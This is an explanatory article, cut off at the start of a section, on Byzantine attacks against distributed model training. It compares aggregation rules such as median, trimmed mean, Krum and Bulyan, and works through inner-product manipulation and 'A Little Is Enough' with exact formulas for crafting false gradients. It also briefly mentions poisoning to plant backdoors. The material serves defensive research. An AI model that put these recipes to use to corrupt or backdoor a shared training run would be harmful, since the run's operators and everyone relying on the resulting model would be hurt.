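# Inner-product manipulation, ALIE and DISSENSUS: how three Byzantine attacks on distributed training differ

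## Distributed training and the rules that combine workers' updates

In a Byzantine attack on distributed training, some of the computers training a machine-learning model together send false updates to spoil or steer it. Inner-product manipulation, "A Little Is Enough" (usually shortened to ALIE) and DISSENSUS are three such attacks. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where Lamport and colleagues used it in 1982 for components that may fail in any way, including by crashing or deliberately sending false information.

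A neural network has a long list of numbers called parameters. Training changes them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step many times, each time using a noisy estimate of the gradient computed from a small random batch of examples.

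Training a large model takes many machines. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for its language model Llama 3 405B, and the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Most of the stops came from faulty GPUs or memory. One company owns all the hardware in such a data centre, but a model can also be trained on machines supplied by strangers. Avraham and colleagues trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them consumer GPUs on internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model of 72 billion parameters with participants who could join without anyone's approval.

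### Training through a server

A worker is a machine that computes updates on its own share of the data, and n is the number of workers. In the simplest arrangement one further machine, the parameter server, holds the model. One round of synchronous SGD, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe it, runs like this:

1. The server sends its current parameters x to every worker.
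2. Each worker i draws a batch from its data and computes a gradient g_i at x.
3. Each worker sends its g_i to the server.
4. The server turns the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule, Agg, and takes a step of size η (the learning rate): x_new = x − η · Agg(g_1, …, g_n).

"Synchronous" means that the server waits for every worker's vector before updating the model. If a vector never arrives, Blanchard and colleagues have the server use a vector of zeros instead. In some systems, workers train on their own for a while and send parameters instead of gradients, but the server combines them in the same way.

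The usual aggregation rule is the plain mean because it reduces noise. If all workers draw their examples from the same source, each honest gradient is the true gradient plus independent noise, and averaging n of them reduces the noise by a factor of √n. In any round, μ is the mean of the honest gradients and σ is their standard deviation in each coordinate. Data centres mostly train without the server, using identical copies of the model that exchange gradients in a collective operation called all-reduce and all apply the same average. The arithmetic is the same as in step 4.

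### Training without a server

A server is a bottleneck, since all traffic passes through it, and if it fails everything stops. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, found that on slow networks training without one can be up to ten times faster. Each worker then keeps its own copy of the model and talks only to its neighbours on a network. The copies stay close to each other through gossip averaging, a method that *Enhancing Parallelism in Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) traces to Xiao and Boyd (2004) and Boyd and colleagues (2006). Every worker replaces its model by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models:

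x_i(new) = Σ_j W_ij · x_j

The mixing weight W_ij is the weight that worker i gives to worker j's model. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, require each worker's weights to be positive for itself and its neighbours, to be zero for everyone else, and to add up to 1. They also require two honest workers to give each other the same weight.

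In this example, five workers form a ring, so each has two neighbours, and every weight is 1/3. Each model is a single number, to keep the sums short.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 | Average | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| After one exchange | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| After two exchanges | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6.67 | 7.33 | 6 | 0.84 |

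Worker 1, for example, has workers 2 and 5 as neighbours and moves to (3 + 6 + 12)/3 = 7. The average of all the workers' models never changes, because the weights are symmetric, and the workers approach it although none of them computes it. The last column shows the consensus distance, the average squared distance between the workers' models and their common average. It would keep falling towards zero with more averaging steps.

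In real training, worker i takes a gradient step to x_i − η g_i in each round, sends the result to its neighbours, and then averages it with theirs. The gradient steps make the workers' copies diverge, more so when the workers hold different data, and gossip brings them closer together again.

### What a Byzantine worker can do

Of the n workers, b are Byzantine, meaning they may send anything in place of an honest gradient or model. The definition covers broken hardware as well as deliberate attacks, but researchers design defences for the worst case, in which one attacker controls all b Byzantine workers.

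Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers propose. An attacker is called omniscient if it sees every honest message before sending any false one. The Byzantine workers can also collude; for example, one may send a message only to make another's look normal. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) also let the attacker corrupt different workers in different rounds, which makes it hard to identify Byzantine workers from their past behavior.

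Few real attackers would know this much. The assumption is useful to defenders because a rule that withstands an omniscient attacker also withstands a weaker one. The three attacks differ in how much of this knowledge they use.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable. In the serverless setting, He and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change an honest worker's state or tamper with messages between honest workers. But because no central machine receives every worker's message in this setting, a Byzantine worker can send each neighbour a different message in the same round.

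With a server, the natural measure of Byzantine influence is b/n. On a network, He and colleagues instead use δ_i, the total mixing weight that honest worker i gives to its Byzantine neighbours. If worker 5 in the ring is Byzantine, then δ_1 = δ_4 = 1/3, while workers 2 and 3 have δ = 0 because the false messages affect them only indirectly, through their neighbours.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) distinguishes two aims an attacker may have. The first is to prevent convergence, so that the model never becomes accurate. The paper considers this aim less interesting because the attacker gains little from a useless model, and a server that checks accuracy on test data every round will notice and can start excluding groups of workers to see what helps. The second is to plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen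 answer on special ones, such as a photograph of one particular person or any image with a small square in the corner. A backdoor hardly changes test accuracy, so the server's usual check does not detect it.

### How one worker ruins the mean

Suppose five workers send gradients for a model with a single parameter. The four honest workers send 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the honest mean μ is 1.0. The fifth is Byzantine and sends −100. If the server averages all five gradients, it gets (4.0 − 100)/5 = −19.2, so it takes a step in the wrong direction that is about 19 times as long as the step from the honest mean.

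An omniscient attacker can choose the result. To bring the mean to −3, the fifth worker sends 5 × (−3) − 4.0 = −19. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker can make any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, in any number of dimensions, equal any vector it likes. Gossip averaging is also a weighted sum. In the ring above, a Byzantine worker 5 could send −900 to worker 1 and +900 to worker 4, which would leave them at −297 and 303 instead of their honest target of 6.

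Byzantine messages of moderate size can also do damage. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, among 40 machines and made two of them Byzantine by flipping their labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). The two machines then computed gradients normally, so their messages had moderate size. With the plain mean, the accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. It was 87.2% with the coordinate-wise median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, two of the rules described below.

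### Median and trimmed mean

Both of these rules treat each coordinate (each parameter) separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value:

Med_k = median of (g_1)_k, …, (g_n)_k, for every coordinate k.

The trimmed mean throws away the b largest and the b smallest values in the coordinate and averages the n − 2b that remain:

TrMean_k = (1/(n − 2b)) · (sum of the values left in coordinate k).

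Sorted, the five messages are −100, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The median is 1.0, the same as the mean of the honest messages. The trimmed mean with b = 1 drops −100 and 1.3 and gives (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 0.9. It is slightly low because the false message caused an honest value, 1.3, to be discarded, and an attacker can always cause a small shift like this.

Yin and colleagues show that the trimmed mean has a better guarantee than the median when each worker holds little data. Unlike the median, though, it requires an estimate of the share of workers that are Byzantine, because it must cut at least that share of values from each end and loses accuracy if it cuts far more. They also show that if n workers each hold s examples and a share α of the workers is Byzantine, no algorithm can bring the error in the learned parameters below the order of α/√s + 1/√(sn). More workers shrink the second term,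 but the first shrinks only with more data per worker or a smaller share of Byzantine workers.

### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, compares whole vectors. They show that two colluders can defeat an obvious way of doing this, which is to pick the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose three honest workers send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and one Byzantine worker sends −100, which moves the mean far from the honest values. A second Byzantine worker sends −24.15, which is exactly the mean of all five messages. The sum of squared distances is about 7,671 for −24.15 and at least 10,833 for any honest value, so the server picks −24.15.

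Krum's remedy is to ignore distant messages when scoring. For each worker i, let N_i be the n − b − 2 messages nearest to g_i. The score is

s(i) = Σ_{j in N_i} ‖g_i − g_j‖²

and Krum outputs the single vector with the lowest score. With n = 5 and b = 1, each message has to answer for its two nearest neighbours only. On the original five numbers:

| Message | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
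| 1.0 | 1.1, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| −100 | 0.6, 1.0 | about 20,321 |

Krum returns 1.1. It can still select a Byzantine vector, but only one that is close to enough honest vectors, and Blanchard and colleagues use this to bound how far the selected vector can be from the true gradient.

Krum returns one worker's vector, which wastes the work of all the others, so Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. Practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, although no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

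### Bulyan

Krum sums squared differences over all coordinates, so in a large model it can miss a large error in a single coordinate. Suppose there are 10,000 parameters and honest gradients scatter around μ with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 200. A vector equal to μ except for 10 added to one coordinate is also at a squared distance of about 200 from an honest gradient, with 100 coming from the honest scatter and 100 from the changed coordinate. Krum's distances therefore don't distinguish this vector from an honest one, although one of its entries is 100 standard deviations off.

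El Mhamdi and colleagues raised this problem in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), and proposed Bulyan as the answer. It works in two stages:

1. Run Krum on the messages, move the winner into a selection set, and repeat on the rest until the set holds n − 2b vectors.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4b values nearest to it.

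Bulyan's second stage is a form of trimmed mean, and it removes the single extreme entry that passed the distance test. This stage lowers the number of Byzantine workers that Bulyan can tolerate. Half of the selected vectors might be Byzantine if b were too large, so Bulyan requires n ≥ 4b + 3. With 25 workers and b = 5, it selects 15 vectors and averages only 5 values per coordinate.

### How many Byzantine workers each rule can bear

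| Rule | Condition | Largest b when n = 25 | Needs b in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | b = 0 | 0 | – |
| Coordinate-wise median | b < n/2 | 12 | no |
| Trimmed mean | b < n/2 | 12 | yes, or an upper bound |
| Krum | 2b + 2 < n | 11 | yes |
| Bulyan | 4b + 3 ≤ n | 5 | yes |

Sources disagree slightly on how many Byzantine workers Krum tolerates. Baruch and colleagues give it the same limit as the median, which is looser than Blanchard and colleagues' own condition. A small change to Krum closes the gap. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) both prove robustness for every b < n/2 with a version that leaves out the b furthest vectors in each score, instead of the original b + 1.

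No rule can work once half the workers are Byzantine, because they can then behave exactly like honest workers with a different gradient, and the rule cannot tell the two groups apart. Bareilles and colleagues measure how robustness worsens as b, the number of Byzantine workers out of n, approaches that limit. Their robustness coefficient κ* is the worst possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean to the average squared distance of the honest vectors from that mean. For every rule, κ* is at least b/(n − 2b). With 25 workers, this bound is 0.33 for b = 5, 3.7 for b = 11 and 12 for b = 12. When b = 12, even the best possible rule's output can therefore be about 3.5 (√12) times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest vector is.

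These numbers are worst cases, but they show that the rules limit how far the output can be from μ, measured in units of the honest workers' disagreement. An output within a few such units of μ counts as a success.

### The assumption behind the rules

The median and the trimmed mean discard extreme values, Krum discards remote vectors, and Bulyan does both in sequence. All of them treat a message's distance from the others as a sign that it is harmful. According to Baruch and colleagues, the defences up to 2019 and the attacks they were designed to stop were based on the assumption that an attacker must make large changes to do damage. Small errors looked harmless because SGD copes well with a little random noise and may even benefit from it.

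The median is still in use. Lidin and colleagues, who train with unvetted participants, rescale each contribution relative to the median length of all contributions so that none can dominate by size alone. A validator also measures whether a sample of the contributions lowers the loss. In November 2026, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a paper about hospitals that train a model together, still listed the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan among its standard defences. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the guarantees for the median and trimmed mean carry over to models with billions of parameters.

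A more basic doubt is about the premise that a message must lie far from the honest ones to do harm. Inner-product manipulation, ALIE and DISSENSUS each violate this premise in a different way.

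## Inner-product manipulation: sending the honest gradient reversed

Inner-product manipulation (IPM) can use false gradients shorter than the honest ones to stop a model from learning. Xie and colleagues proposed it in 2019 after noticing that robust aggregation rules guarantee an output close to the honest mean, while gradient descent needs an output that points in the right direction. Late in training, a vector can be close to the honest mean and still point the wrong way.

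### Distance and direction

Let ∇F be the true gradient, meaning the gradient of the loss over all the data. If the server steps against a vector u with learning rate η, the loss changes by about

F(x − η·u) − F(x) ≈ −η · ⟨∇F, u⟩

The inner product ⟨∇F, u⟩ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. The loss falls when it is positive, meaning the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees, and rises when it is negative.

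A bound on distance does not always settle the sign. If u lies within a distance R of ∇F, then

⟨∇F, u⟩ ≥ ‖∇F‖ · (‖∇F‖ − R)

and the right-hand side is positive only while R is smaller than the gradient's length. Take R = 2. With a gradient of length 10, the inner product is at least 80. With a gradient of length 1, it can be as low as −1. Xie and colleagues accept the distance bounds that earlier work had proved, and argue that they are not enough to protect SGD.

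They therefore propose a new definition. A rule tolerates Byzantine workers if, whatever those workers send,

⟨∇F, E[Agg(g_1, …, g_n)]⟩ ≥ 0

where E is the average over the honest workers' random batches. This is a weak requirement, since a rule that always returned the zero vector would meet it and never train anything. A rule that violates it can be driven uphill on average.

Blanchard and colleagues had already required a strictly positive inner product in their definition of resilience, but they could prove that Krum meets this requirement only while the gradient is long compared with its noise. With 25 workers, their proof requires the true gradient to be about 11 times as long as the typical error of one honest gradient if 5 workers are Byzantine, and about 59 times as long if 11 are. Making batches 100 times as large cuts this error only by a factor of 10.

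### The false message

In the attack, every Byzantine worker sends the same vector:

g_false = −ε · μ

Here μ is the honest mean, and the attack strength ε is a positive number. With ε = 1 the message is the honest mean reversed, and with ε = 0.1 it is a tenth of that length, pointing the same way. Setting ε = 0 would give a vector of zeros. Some papers call the attack Fall of Empires (FOE), after the title of the 2019 paper.

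Against a plain average the effect is easy to work out. The n − b honest gradients add up to (n − b)·μ and the false ones to −εb·μ, so the server gets

mean = ((n − b − εb) / n) · μ

The plain average points backwards when ε > (n − b)/b. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) derives the same threshold. With 25 workers, it is 24 if one is Byzantine and 4 if five are. Below the threshold, the attack only shortens the step. The threshold is above 1 whenever most workers are honest, so a false gradient no longer than the honest mean cannot reverse the average.

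It can reverse the median and Krum, the rules that were meant to be safer.

### Against the median: a large ε

The paper's example for the median has three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2, which makes the median of all five values −0.1. The server therefore steps in the wrong direction, even though the gradient it picked came from an honest worker and is only 0.2 from the honest mean.

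When n = 2b + 1, the Byzantine workers are one short of a majority. If they all send values below every honest one, the middle value is the smallest honest value. Because of noise, that value often has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

For the exact IPM message, the result in any coordinate with a positive honest mean μ_k is

Med_k = the larger of (smallest honest value) and (−ε · μ_k)

A small ε thus makes the median return the false value. In the example, ε = 0.5 gives two messages of −0.05 and a median of −0.05. Raising ε makes the output more negative until it reaches the smallest honest value, −0.1 here. Raising it further has no effect. When the mean is tiny compared with the noise, ε has to be large to reach that limit, so a large ε suits an attack on the median.

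Xie and colleagues' first theorem puts a condition on this. It takes n = 2b + 1, honest gradients that all average to ∇F, and noise with a standard deviation of at least σ in every coordinate. If every coordinate of the gradient satisfies

|∇F_k| < σ / √(n − b − 1)

then some choice of Byzantine messages makes the inner product between ∇F and the expected median negative. With 25 workers and 12 of them Byzantine, the limit is σ/√12, or 0.29σ. The proof places all false values beyond the honest ones, on the side opposite to the gradient, and then uses a bound that puts the expected smallest honest value at least σ/√(n − b − 1) below the mean.

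That last step fails for very lopsided noise. If an honest value is 0 with probability 99% and 1 with probability 1%, its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the theorem's condition holds for 13 honest workers. But honest values are never negative, so with an honest majority the median cannot be negative either. For ordinary bell-shaped noise the theorem is true, but its limit is much lower than necessary. The smallest of 13 normally distributed values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack can reverse any coordinate in which the gradient is below 1.67σ, almost six times the theorem's limit.

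The trimmed mean similarly limits the effect of a false value. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the output rises linearly with a single inserted value while that value is within the range the rule keeps, and stays constant once the rule trims it. In the earlier example with honest values from 0.6 to 1.3, replacing the false −100 with −1 would leave the trimmed mean at 0.9.

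### Against Krum: a small ε

Krum returns one of the messages it receives, so the attacker has to get its own message chosen. A long reversed vector lies far from the honest gradients and gets a bad score. A short one can lie close enough to them to be chosen, and its score improves further because the other Byzantine workers send identical copies, which are at distance zero.

In the paper's example, the six honest gradients are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217. Three Byzantine workers each send −0.1, which corresponds to ε = 0.46. With n = 9 and b = 3, a message's score is the sum of its squared distances to the four nearest messages.

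| Message | Four nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (three copies) | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.02 | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.02, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.02, 0.26, 0, 0.38 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.14, 0.38, 0.02, 0.5 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.26, 0.5, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.4320 |

Krum returns −0.1. The plain mean of the same nine numbers is +0.11, so here a server without a defense would have moved in the right direction. The attack works only down to −0.22, where ε is about 1. At that point the copies tie with the honest value 0.14 on Krum's score, and below that Krum chooses 0.14.

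The second theorem makes the argument general. It takes n = 2b + 3, the most Byzantine workers that Krum allows, and assumes three things about the honest gradients and ε:

- no honest gradient lies farther from μ than the length of μ itself;
- any two honest gradients are at least some distance β apart;
- ε is small enough that ε·‖μ‖ ≤ β.

Each score has n − b − 2 terms. For a false vector, b − 1 of these are the other copies and cost nothing, which leaves two honest neighbours. Neither can be farther away than (2 + ε)·‖μ‖, so the false vector's score is at most 2(2 + ε)²·‖μ‖². An honest gradient has no neighbours for free. Each of its n − b − 2 terms is at least ε²·‖μ‖², whether the neighbour is honest (by the choice of ε) or false (because the first assumption keeps every honest gradient at least ε·‖μ‖ away from −εμ). The copies therefore win if

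n − b > 2(2 + ε)²/ε² + 2

This requires many workers. For ε = 1 there must be at least 21 honest workers and 18 Byzantine ones, and for ε = 0.1 at least 885 and 882. Xie and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a rough calculation suggests that the attack is much easier in a large model.

With many parameters, noise puts every honest gradient at about the same distance r from μ and about √2·r from every other honest gradient. The false vector −εμ has none of that noise, so its squared distance to an honest gradient is only about r² + (1 + ε)²·‖μ‖². With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, a copy's score contains two such distances. An honest gradient's score contains twelve distances, which come to 24r² if its nearest neighbours are all honest. So the copies win while

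(1 + ε)·‖μ‖ < 3.3·r

If the noise has the same norm as the honest mean, the attack gets past Krum with any ε up to about 2.3. For ε = 10 to get past Krum, the noise norm would have to be more than three times that of the mean.

### The 2019 experiments

Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on 25 workers, each drawing batches of 50 images, and averaged ten runs of each experiment. The model trained normally for a while before the attack began. In every round after that, they replaced a randomly chosen set of honest gradients, 12 when attacking the median and 11 when attacking Krum.

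| Rule | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | fails |
| Median | 0.1 | fails |
| Median | 0 | stops making progress |
| Median | −10 | trains successfully |
| Krum | 0.1 | fails |
| Krum | 0.5 | fails |
| Krum | 1 | fails |
| Krum | 10 | trains successfully |

The median formula above explains the result at ε = 0. When 12 of the 25 values are zero, the median is exactly zero in any coordinate where the honest values have mixed signs. With 13 noisy honest values, most coordinates are like that, so the model barely moves. A negative ε puts the false values on the same side as the honest mean, which does no harm.

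With 12 Byzantine workers and ε = 0.1, a plain average would have kept moving in the right direction at a little under half its normal speed, yet the median failed. This is good evidence that training can fail even when a distance bound holds. But the experiment used one small network and one dataset, with almost half the workers corrupted and every worker drawing on the same data, so it is weak evidence about how often such failures would happen elsewhere.

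Earlier tests had not exposed the problem. Blanchard and colleagues had tried a reversed vector against Krum, but they scaled it to a large length, which Krum is good at rejecting. Yin and colleagues had tested the median with flipped labels. False values must all be on one side of the honest values to move a median, but Xie and colleagues think it very likely that the flipped labels produced false gradients on both sides in each coordinate, where they roughly cancel out.

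### Why it gets easier near a minimum

As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise does not, because each worker still draws a random batch. Both theorems depend on the ratio between the gradient and the noise, so the attack gets stronger as the model improves.

Adding 1 to every honest value in the examples represents an earlier stage of training, when the gradient is larger but the noise is the same. The three honest values for the median become 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Together with the attackers' −4 and −2, they have a median of 0.9, which is a slightly short step in the right direction. The six honest values for Krum now run from 1 to 1.5, and no negative number is close enough to them for Krum to select it.

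This also suggests a limit on the damage. An attack that pushes the model uphill makes the gradient longer again, so on a simple bowl-shaped loss the attack should stop pushing the model further uphill and leave it hovering some way from the minimum. Some later theory guarantees only this kind of result. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) has two conditions. Its direction condition, like Blanchard and colleagues', holds only where the true gradient outweighs the aggregation error. Its relaxed condition holds in every round, but it leaves an error floor that no choice of step size or momentum removes. The floor grows with the noise and with the aggregation rule's worst-case error. For Krum on MNIST, the factor measuring that worst-case error rises from 10.5 to 18 when the Byzantine share goes from 30% to 40%.

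### Fewer Byzantine workers and less knowledge

The theorems cover only the maximum number of Byzantine workers that each rule formally tolerates. The table extends the calculations above to fewer Byzantine workers, for 25 workers in total and Gaussian noise. The median column assumes a large ε.

| Byzantine workers | Plain mean reverses if ε is above | Median reverses a coordinate if the gradient there is below | Krum returns the false vector if (1 + ε)·‖μ‖ is below |
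|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.05σ | 1.0r |
| 5 | 4 | 0.31σ | 1.25r |
| 11 | 1.27 | 1.21σ | 3.3r |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.67σ | outside Krum's limit |

The median recovers quickly as the number of attackers falls, but Krum does not. When the noise has a larger norm than the honest mean, a short vector without noise is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other, so Krum can choose it even if only one Byzantine worker sends it.

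*SWB-DM* (2026) reports a test that fits this. It ran Krum with 10 workers, 2 of them Byzantine, which is well within Krum's formal limit. The false gradients had the same length as the honest mean, so ε was 1. By the same rough calculation, Krum selects such a gradient once the noise is about 1.7 times as long as the mean. Accuracy fell to 10.00%, compared with 51.15% under ALIE. The paper concludes that Krum's condition on the number of workers is necessary but does not protect it against attacks of this class.

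The attacker also has to know μ. The theorems assume an omniscient attacker, who gets it from the honest messages. Without that access, the Byzantine workers could compute honest gradients on their own data, average them and reverse the result. If their data resemble everyone else's, five such workers would estimate the gradient with noise of about 0.45σ in each coordinate. This error matters less against Krum, because the attack multiplies the estimate by a small ε, which shrinks the error too.

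Sign flipping is a cruder version in which each Byzantine worker reverses its own gradient and needs to know nothing about the others. These reversed gradients carry their own noise and are not copies of each other, so they lose both advantages against Krum. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with 5 of 20 workers Byzantine and the data split at random, Krum reached 67.47% accuracy without an attack, 65.24% under sign flipping and 58.17% under IPM with ε = 0.5.

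### Choosing ε

The same tests compare ε = 0.5 with ε = 100. With 5 of 20 workers Byzantine, the plain mean reverses when ε exceeds 3, so the first value is well below the threshold and the second is far above it. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, for workers that send a gradient in every round.

| Rule | No attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 82.35 | 81.22 | 10.00 |
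| Median | 78.78 | 44.42 | 33.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.06 | 51.30 | 34.97 |
| Krum | 67.47 | 58.17 | 50.60 |

The mean loses little accuracy at ε = 0.5 but falls to the level of guessing at ε = 100. The median and trimmed mean lose much more than the mean at ε = 0.5, and their losses grow somewhat at ε = 100. Krum's row is puzzling, because Krum should have rejected messages 100 times as long as the honest mean. When the workers trained for 50 steps before sending anything, Krum behaved as the theory predicts: its accuracy was 72.04% without an attack, 54.53% at ε = 0.5 and 72.32% at ε = 100. I know of no explanation in the theory for the difference.

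Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the name "IPM" inconsistently. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) uses it for ε = 0.1, but calls the same formula sign flipping at ε = 1 and strong sign flipping at ε = 5. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses the name "mimic attack" for Byzantine workers that behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest mean. ByzFL, an open-source library for testing defences, also uses a strength of 2 by default, according to its documentation page *Inner Product Manipulation (IPM)*. That strength reverses a plain average only if more than a third of the workers are Byzantine. A defence that withstands "IPM" in one paper may therefore fail at a strength that the paper didn't test.

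The attack's effect also depends on the optimizer. Malinovsky and colleagues study Muon, which sets the length of each step separately from the length of the combined update. If a rule returned −0.1·μ, plain SGD would move the model backwards slowly, but Muon would take a full-length step in the wrong direction, so the attacker could make ε small without shortening the step.

Other researchers let the attacker search for the best strength. The library described in *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) includes a variant called Opt-IPM, which tries a range of strengths on the current honest gradients and keeps the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean. The 2026 paper on differential privacy does the same in each round, writing the message as (1 − γ)·μ, which is the usual formula with ε = γ − 1. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness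 in Distributed Learning* (2025) also tunes the strength to maximize this distance. In its system, workers save bandwidth by sending only some coordinates of each gradient, and the false messages must use the same coordinates.

Such a search takes more knowledge than the basic attack, since the attacker must be able to run the server's rule. It also measures success by distance, which Xie and colleagues had argued was the wrong measure. For IPM, distance and inner product mostly agree, because every false message lies on the line through μ and zero. Against Krum, the search finds the longest reversed vector that Krum will still accept. In the nine-number example, that is just short of −0.22, about twice as far below zero as the −0.1 that Xie and colleagues used.

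## "A Little Is Enough": shifting gradients by a fraction of their spread

Inner-product manipulation places a reversed gradient close to the honest ones, while ALIE, which Baruch and colleagues published in the same year, hides its false gradient within the honest workers' natural spread. Honest gradients differ because each worker draws its own batch, so any rule that keeps them must tolerate differences of that size. An attacker who knows the size of the spread can shift every coordinate by a fraction of it, and the result looks like an honest gradient with slightly unlucky noise. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) uses the name "inner-product manipulation" for both attacks, since both hide small changes within the variance of the honest gradients. However, the two attacks use different false vectors and require the attacker to know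 different things.

### The false vector

The recipe in the 2019 preprint has five steps:

1. The Byzantine workers compute honest updates on their own data and pool them.
2. In each coordinate k, the attacker takes the mean μ_k and the standard deviation σ_k of the pooled values.
3. The attacker counts how many honest workers it needs on its side to form a majority: s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b, where the brackets mean rounding down.
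4. From a table of the normal distribution, it reads off the number z such that about s honest workers should lie more than z standard deviations from the mean, on the chosen side.
5. Every Byzantine worker sends the same vector, with (g_false)_k = μ_k + z · σ_k in every coordinate.

In step 3, if s honest values lie beyond the false value, they and the b false values form a majority, so the median must be the false value.

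Suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter and three of them are Byzantine. The four honest gradients are −0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so μ is 0.1 and σ is about 0.25. A majority is four workers, so the three attackers need one honest worker on their side (s = 1). One in four normally distributed values lies more than 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, and one in four lies that far below it. The attacker picks the lower side and sends −0.07 three times. The sorted values are −0.3, −0.07, −0.07, −0.07, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so the median is −0.07. The trimmed mean with b = 3 is also −0.07, because it discards the three smallest and three largest values. Both rules therefore step in the wrong direction, even though −0.07 is closer to the honest mean than two of the four honest gradients are. The plain mean is +0.03, which has the right sign.

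In the preprint, workers send their parameters after training, not their gradients, but the attack works the same way on both. All workers start a round from the same parameters, so after one SGD step the spread of their parameters equals the spread of their gradients times the learning rate.

### Two values of z

Baruch and colleagues' own example has 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine. A majority is 26, so s = 2. The preprint then looks for the largest z that satisfies

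Φ(z) < (n − s) / n

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. Here the right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

Later papers use a different fraction:

Φ(z) < (n − b − s) / (n − b)

This gives 24/26 = 0.923 and z = 1.43. One reviewer of the conference submission wrote out the condition with this second fraction, so Baruch and colleagues probably made the change between the preprint and the submission.

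The second version is correct. The 24 Byzantine workers all sit at the false value, so only the 26 honest workers can lie beyond it. The attack needs two of them to do so. On average, one does at z = 1.75 (4% of the 26) and two do at z = 1.43, but the number varies between coordinates. If the noise is normal and the attacker knows μ and σ exactly, at least two honest values lie beyond the false one in about 28% of coordinates at z = 1.75 and about 60% at z = 1.43. The preprint claims that the false value becomes the median "with high probability", but neither z achieves this.

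When b is this large, the attack is almost as effective even if the false value is not the median. If too few honest values lie beyond the false one, the median is one of the highest honest values, or falls between two of them, and these are also far from the mean. As with IPM, raising the strength moves the median only up to a limit set by the honest workers.

The two formulas differ more when there are fewer Byzantine workers. With 12 of 51 workers Byzantine, the preprint's formula gives 0.60 and the corrected one gives 0.36. With only one of the 51 Byzantine, the corrected formula gives exactly 0, since one worker cannot take over the median.

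### What the attacker has to know

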